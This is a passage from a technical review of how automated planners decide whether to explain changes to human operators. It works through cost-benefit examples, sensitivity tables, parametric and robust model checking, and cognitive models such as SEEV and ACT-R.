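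Simple rules also make silence more informative, because an operator who hears nothing has more reason to assume that all is clear. In the example with 100 changes, the system that predicts surprise leaves 64 changes unexplained, and the operator misunderstands 4 of them, or 6%. If a planner used the same predictions but dropped half of the messages because the operator was busy, it would leave 82 changes unexplained, and the operator would misunderstand 12 of them, or 15%.

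Defenders of systems that weigh costs can reply that simple rules also leave people uninformed. A system that explains only when asked tells nothing to an operator who doesn't suspect there is anything to ask about. A system that must send a message whenever a rule requires one also can't withhold a harmful message, such as the alarm that made the plant operator stop too many good changes.

A designer can answer much of the objection by letting the planner decide only whether to interrupt. The explanation stays available to anyone who opens it, and the system logs each decision not to interrupt, with the reason. This does not help if the change takes effect before the operator looks. For changes that nobody can undo, the designer could require a message and let the planner choose only its form and timing. The operator would then receive some unnecessary messages, but the planner could not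 leave an irreversible change unreported to save a few minutes.

### The costs that a simple rule implies

A designer who adopts a simple rule still makes an assumption about costs. In the same example, the system that waits for questions leaves 82 changes unexplained, and the operator misunderstands 10 of them. Explaining all 82 would avoid those 10 misunderstandings, for a gain of 10 × 30 = 300, or about 3.7 per message. If the system can't tell which changes are confusing, waiting is better only when an unrequested message costs more than that.

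Explaining is worthwhile when the gain, q(p1 − p0)V, is greater than C, so always explaining is the best policy only if C is below the smallest gain in any situation. Suppose q = 0.8, V = 100, and three kinds of task are equally common.

| Task | Chance without and with explanation | Gain before cost | Net gain if C = 3 | Net gain if C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 0.3 and 0.6 | 24 | 21 | 14 |
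| Partly familiar | 0.5 and 0.7 | 16 | 13 | 6 |
| Routine | 0.9 and 0.95 | 4 | 1 | −6 |

Always explaining is the best policy if an explanation costs less than 4. Between 4 and 14.7, the average gain from an explanation, it is still better than never explaining, but the system would do better not to explain the routine tasks. If there were also a task that the operator already understood completely, always explaining would be best only if explanations were free.

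At a cost of 10 per explanation, always explaining gains an average of 4.7 per task, while a planner with accurate estimates gains 6.7 by not explaining routine tasks. If the planner overestimates the operator's chance of success on unfamiliar tasks without an explanation, putting it at 0.55, it calculates a gain of only 4 before cost and doesn't explain those tasks either. Its average gain then falls to 2, less than half the gain from always explaining.

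## How far the decisions depend on the assumed operator

A planner that badly overestimates an operator can do worse than a system that explains everything. Designers can easily make this error because few planners that weigh explanations use numbers measured from people.

### What the planners assume

The table compares the main systems. The sensor network explained nothing, but Cámara and colleagues published its operator model in full.

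| System | Operator model | Source of its numbers | Costs counted | Reward | Tests with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor network | Presence, training, stress | Formulas the researchers chose | Delay, running cost of machines | Speed and low running cost | None |
| News website | Chance of success with and without an explanation | Assumed | Delay | System utility | None mentioned |
| Industrial plant | What the operator knows and can do | Assumed | Delay, bad judgement | System utility | None mentioned |
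| Delivery robot | Training, attention, grasp of the task | Ideas from cognitive science | None named in the abstract | System goals | None mentioned |
| Grid game | Personality score | Assumed effect of traits | Time to explain and to respond | System utility | Simulated players only |
| MEGA (damaged building) | Copy of the person's map | Given to the planner | Corrections, extra cost of the route | Low total of the two | 27 players |
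| Armour game | Trust and workload | Fitted to 588 missions | Decision time | Fast searches and decisions | 197 new players |
| Quarto tutor | Knowledge of each fact, four personal properties | Updated from each person's feedback | None for time | Understanding | 199 people |
| Alerts for inattentive users | Engagement | Chosen by the researchers | Advice ignored later | Correct decisions | None |

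The systems with the best evidence about people are games in which a person responds every few seconds. The two systems closest to a control room, the news website and the plant, rely on assumed operators. Cámara and colleagues say designers could use machine learning to obtain the costs and delays of tactics, but this requires records of operators doing the job.

MEGA's planner had an exact copy of each player's map, so the map game could not show what happens when the copy is wrong. Only the armour game tested its planner on a different group of people from the one its numbers came from.

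### How close the break-even points are

Changing a probability can change the best policy even if the states and actions stay the same. *1-2-3-Go! Policy Synthesis for Parameterized Markov Decision Processes via Decision-Tree Learning* (2024) presents a method that learns a policy from small models and applies it to larger ones. The method failed on one model because a parameter that affected only the probabilities changed the best policy.

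In the basic rule's example, the operator takes in an explanation with probability q = 0.8. If they do, the chance of success rises from p0 = 0.5 to p1 = 0.7. The explanation costs C = 15, and success is worth V = 100, so explaining first is worth 1 more than asking at once. The table shows the value of each quantity that would cancel this gain if the others stayed the same.

| Quantity | Assumed value | Break-even value |
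|---|---|---|
| q | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| p1 | 0.7 | 0.6875 |
| p0 | 0.5 | 0.5125 |
| V | 100 | 93.75 |
| C | 15 | 16 |

The decision is most sensitive to the two chances of success, where an error of 1.25 percentage points can reverse it. A designer would have to observe about 5,200 tasks to estimate a chance near 0.7 that precisely with 95% confidence.

That effort would rarely be worthwhile, because a wrong decision loses only the difference between the two options. Explaining loses 0.6 per task if p1 is really 0.68, but 15 if the explanation doesn't help at all and p1 is 0.5. A designer should therefore worry less about close calls than about estimates that may be far off.

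Estimates from a few trials can be far off. In *Anticipate, Adapt, Act* (2026), a household robot predicts how a person's actions will turn out. The researchers observed 10 trials of each of 11 cooking and cleaning tasks to get initial probabilities, which the robot refined in later trials. If a person succeeds in 7 trials out of 10, the true chance of success could plausibly be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.93. The person was also simulated, with random variation added, so more trials would bring the robot's estimates closer to the simulation's behavior but not necessarily to a real person's.

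### When the shape of the function decides

The capability function from the sensor network study has steps at training scores of 0.4 and 0.8. This calculation assumes that an explanation has the same effect as 0.02 more training and that the operator has no stress. It extends the model by Cámara and colleagues, who did not model explanation. The right-hand column instead uses a straight line, where the chance of success equals the training score.

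| Training, before and after | Chance with the stepped function | Rise | Rise with a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 and 0.32 | 0.10 and 0.107 | 0.007 | 0.02 |
| 0.39 and 0.41 | 0.13 and 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| 0.50 and 0.52 | 0.50 and 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.79 and 0.81 | 0.79 and 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| 0.90 and 0.92 | 1.00 and 1.00 | 0 | 0.02 |

With q = 0.8, V = 100 and C = 15, an explanation has to raise the chance by at least 0.1875. A planner with the stepped function would explain only to operators within 0.02 of a step, which is 4% of the training scale, and a planner with the straight line would never explain.

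If the explanation cost only 1, a planner using the straight line would explain to everyone. A planner using the stepped function would still not explain to operators with scores below 0.38 or above 0.8, so the two would disagree about 58% of the scale, even though the operators and the explanation are the same.

The operator's stress does not affect whether the planner explains first when the only cost of explaining is lost time, but it does when explaining has a fixed cost. With a fixed cost of 15, the planner stops explaining to the operator with training 0.39 once stress rises above 3.3.

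The shape of the function also affects whether the system should call on the operator. In the sensor network, this was worthwhile when the operator's chance of success was above a threshold somewhere between 0.13 and 0.2. A calm operator with training 0.3 has a chance of 0.1 under the stepped function, so the system automates the job, but a chance of 0.3 under the straight line, so the system asks the operator. With the straight line, the operator would be the better choice in 48% to 60% of all combinations of training and stress, up from 45%.

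Smooth curves avoid such jumps. *MILE* (2025) models when a person takes over from a robot. The person has to decide before seeing the robot's next action, so the model compares the value of the person's own action with that of the action they expect from the robot. The larger the advantage of their own action, the likelier they are to take over, and a constant c represents the effort of doing so. In simplified form,

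chance of taking over = Φ(advantage − c)

where Φ is the S-shaped curve of the normal distribution. If c = 1 and the advantage rises from 1.0 to 1.1, the chance rises from 0.50 to 0.54, and a rise of 0.1 never has a larger effect than this.

A smooth curve suits an operator on the loop, because an explanation changes what the person expects the system to do, and a small change in that expectation causes a small change in behaviour. The curve can also be wrong, because an operator who suddenly understands what an alarm means may go from almost certain failure to almost certain success, much as the stepped function implies.

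### What the model leaves out

An operator model may leave out how people change, even if its numbers and functions are right for the current task. Suppose the task in the basic example comes up 20 times and the planner treats each time as the first. It calculates a gain of 1 per task from explaining, or 20 in total, so it explains every time.

Suppose the operator habituates to the messages, so that each one makes them a little less attentive and lowers q by 5% of its current value. By the third message, q is 0.72, below the break-even point. Explaining loses about 95 over the 20 tasks.

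*Learning.* Suppose q stays at 0.8, but an operator who has understood the explanation once remembers it. Explaining every time gains 95, more than the planner expected, but explaining only the first two times gains 351, because later explanations mostly repeat what the operator already knows.

In the basic example, attention accounts for 2 of the total cost of 15. If a tired operator needs twice the effort to read a message, the total rises to 17 and the planner should stop explaining until the next shift.

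Whatever the value of q, this planner either always explains or never does, so it won't explain twice and then stop. To find that better policy, the designer has to add the operator's memory to the model.

*AToM* (2025), a study of robots that interact with people over a long period, finds a similar gap in other models of human behaviour. Some of these models sort people into types with different habits and preferences, which helps a designer interpret what people do but doesn't explain why the same person behaves differently after repeated interactions.

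People also react to what they expect the system to do. *Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans* (2025) examines robots that move near people who may not have noticed them or may not care about avoiding a collision. The robot infers from a person's actions whether they are aware of the danger, which the model represents as a yes or no. The study finds that robots plan much less efficiently if their model ignores people's predictions of the robot's movements, and that both robot and person then stray from their best paths.

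An operator who is used to hearing about every unusual change may take silence as a sign that a change is routine. The chance of success without an explanation, p0, then depends on how often the system normally explains. If a designer measures p0 while the system explains everything and then installs a planner that explains less, the measured value may no longer apply.

### Mapping the decision

*Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) describes several ways to handle uncertain numbers and reports that researchers have already used some of them on self-adaptive systems.

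A designer can start with a parameter sweep, repeating the calculation with many different values, as Cámara and colleagues did for training and stress. A sweep is easy to understand, but trying every combination of ten values for each of six quantities takes a million runs. It can also miss a narrow region between two tested values, such as the 4% of the training scale where the planner with the stepped function would explain.

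*Parametric model checking* leaves the uncertain quantities as letters and works out the result as a formula. For the basic example with unknown q and p1, the gain from explaining is

100 × q × (p1 − 0.5) − 15

A designer who thinks that q lies between 0.6 and 0.9, and p1 between 0.6 and 0.8, can use the method in *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models* (2019) to find out which part of this range favours explaining. The method divides the range into rectangles, checks whether all the values in each one satisfy a requirement, and splits the rectangles that give no clear answer.

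The requirement here is that explaining gains at least as much as it costs. The gain rises with both q and p1, so over any rectangle of q and p1 values it is lowest at one corner and highest at the opposite corner. Calculating the gain at those two corners therefore gives its range over the rectangle. Halving the ranges of both q and p1 gives four rectangles to check.

| q | p1 | Lowest gain | Highest gain | Result |
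|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 to 0.9 | 0.7 to 0.8 | 0 | 12 | explain |
| 0.6 to 0.75 | 0.6 to 0.7 | −9 | 0 | ask at once |
| 0.6 to 0.75 | 0.7 to 0.8 | −3 | 7.5 | undecided |
| 0.75 to 0.9 | 0.6 to 0.7 | −7.5 | 3 | undecided |

The designer cuts each undecided rectangle into four in the same way. Explaining is the better choice in two of the eight new rectangles, asking at once is better in two, and four are still undecided. This reduces the undecided share of the range from a half to a quarter. Further cuts would narrow the undecided region to a thin band around the break-even line, and explaining would be the better choice in a little under half of the range.

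Realistic models have many more states and unknown parameters, and their formulas can be far more complicated. But *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* (Jansen, Junges and Katoen, 2022) reports that automatic tools can analyse models with millions of states and thousands of parameters, so the size of an operator model is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

The map shows which parameter values would change the decision, but not which ones describe the operator on duty. It also applies only to the designer's model of the operator. If that model leaves out habituation, every rectangle marked "explain" may be wrong by the third message.

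### Planning for the worst case

A planner can choose an option that does reasonably well across the range of possible values without finding the true ones. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe uncertain, or robust, Markov models, which can use a range instead of a single probability when limited data leave the probabilities in doubt.

In the example, explaining and then asking is worth between 41 and 62, depending on q and p1. Asking at once is always worth 50. A planner designed to maximize the guaranteed result should ask at once.

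A different cautious rule, which minimises the largest possible regret, leads to the opposite choice. Regret is how much worse the planner does than it would have done with the other option. Explaining can be worse by up to 9 and asking at once by up to 12, so this rule favours explaining. Choosing by the guaranteed result seems more appropriate if a single bad outcome would be a disaster, whereas minimising regret may suit a system that makes many small decisions.

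Both rules depend on the ends of the ranges, which are hard to justify. If the designer lowered the upper limit for p1 from 0.8 to 0.75, asking at once would be at most 7.5 worse, and the regret rule would also favour asking.

Over a longer plan, the worst case may not resemble any real person. If the model allows a new worst value at every step, the planner prepares for an operator who ignores every useful message and carefully reads the useless ones. This protects the system against almost anything but makes explanations look much less valuable than they are.

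### Measuring first

A designer can also measure the operator before deciding, but this is useful only if the result could change the decision. If p1 were 0.7 and q were certain to lie between 0.8 and 0.95, the planner should explain regardless of the exact value of q, so a study to find that value would not help.

With the wider ranges, measuring has some value. If every combination of q and p1 in those ranges is equally likely, explaining on average gains exactly as much as it loses, so the planner could choose either option.

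| What the designer learns before deciding | Average gain per task |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| q | 0.75 |
| p1 | 1.9 |
| Both | 2.0 |

The designer should usually measure p1 first, because also knowing q adds very little. A study of p1 that cost 100 would recover its cost after about 53 tasks. Measuring q instead would be better value only if it cost less than 40% as much as measuring p1. It might cost that little, because software can log whether people open a message, but opening a message doesn't prove that they understood it.

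*Quantitative Verification with Adaptive Uncertainty Reduction* (Alasmari, Calinescu and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that automates this kind of choice for software. In one example, a web server has to handle at least 92% of requests successfully. After a few observations, the 99% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 76% to 98%, so engineers can't tell whether the server meets this requirement. The method then collects more data in several rounds, choosing which components to test in each round based partly on how strongly each one affects the result and how much the test costs. It stops when the interval no longer includes 92%.

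This works because engineers can test each component separately, as often as they like. They can't retest an operator under the same conditions, because someone who has taken part in ten trials of an explanation has learned from them and is no longer a beginner. For an attack that happens once a year, the only practical option may be a simulated exercise, in which people know that nothing is at stake.

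Some of the most important checks need few trials, however. At a training score of 0.39, the stepped capability function predicts that a calm operator has a 13% chance of success, whereas the straight line predicts 39%. A designer could have 20 calm operators with about that score each try to add a machine, and accept the straight line if at least six succeed. This test would identify the right function about 96% of the time if the steps are real and about 85% if the straight line is correct. The choice of function changes decisions across much of the training scale, and testing it this way takes only 20 attempts, while finding p1 to within 1.25 percentage points takes thousands.

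Existing records can sometimes replace new trials. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe a study that used clinical data to find typical patterns in how people with diabetes use insulin pumps, and another in which researchers learned from the logs of an app with thousands of users. For a pharmacy, researchers converted experts' estimates of working conditions into rates of human error. This approach is quick, but its accuracy depends on the experts' judgement.

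### Numbers from cognitive models

Psychologists have built models of attention and decision-making that could supply some of the missing values. One of them, SEEV, predicts where people look from how noticeable something is (salience), how hard it is to look at (effort), how often the person expects new information there (expectancy), and how much that information matters (value).

SEEV could help a planner decide where to display a message, but it covers only the first part of q. Suppose it predicts that an operator will look at the right panel in time with probability 0.9. For q to reach the break-even value of 0.75, an operator who looks must understand the message at least 83% of the time. SEEV doesn't predict how often operators will understand a message, or how much the explanation would improve their work.

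ACT-R covers more of the process. It is a general computer model of the mind that simulates perception, memory and action in steps of about 50 milliseconds. Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, used an ACT-R model of a driver to design a controller for a car that follows another car. ("HCPS" stands for human-centred cyber-physical systems.) They worked as follows:

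1. A learning program presented the simulated driver with different sequences of gaps to the car in front and recorded the reactions. From these it built a simple driver model with 13 states and 52 transitions.
2. The researchers combined this model with models of the two cars, sensor errors and the controller. The controller can accept the driver's choice of speed, give a hint to check the gap again, or brake.
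3. A model checker treated the result as a game and looked for a strategy that always keeps the driver's car behind the other one until it reaches its destination.

The strategy's guarantee holds only for a driver who behaves like the model. The learned driver always reacts in the same way to the same sequence of gaps, whereas ACT-R can include random variation and real drivers do vary. The game therefore accounts for sensor errors but for little variation in human behaviour. Hints also carry no penalty, because the requirements limit when the controller may brake but not how often it may interrupt the driver with a hint.

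Hajnorouzi and colleagues propose to catch errors in the simple model by running the controller with the full ACT-R driver model. Whenever the controller failed, the learning program would use that case to improve the simple model, and the model checker would look for a new strategy. They have not yet applied this loop, and they say tests with people are still necessary. A controller that passed every check against ACT-R could still fail with a driver who had stopped listening to its hints, unless the ACT-R model included that behaviour.
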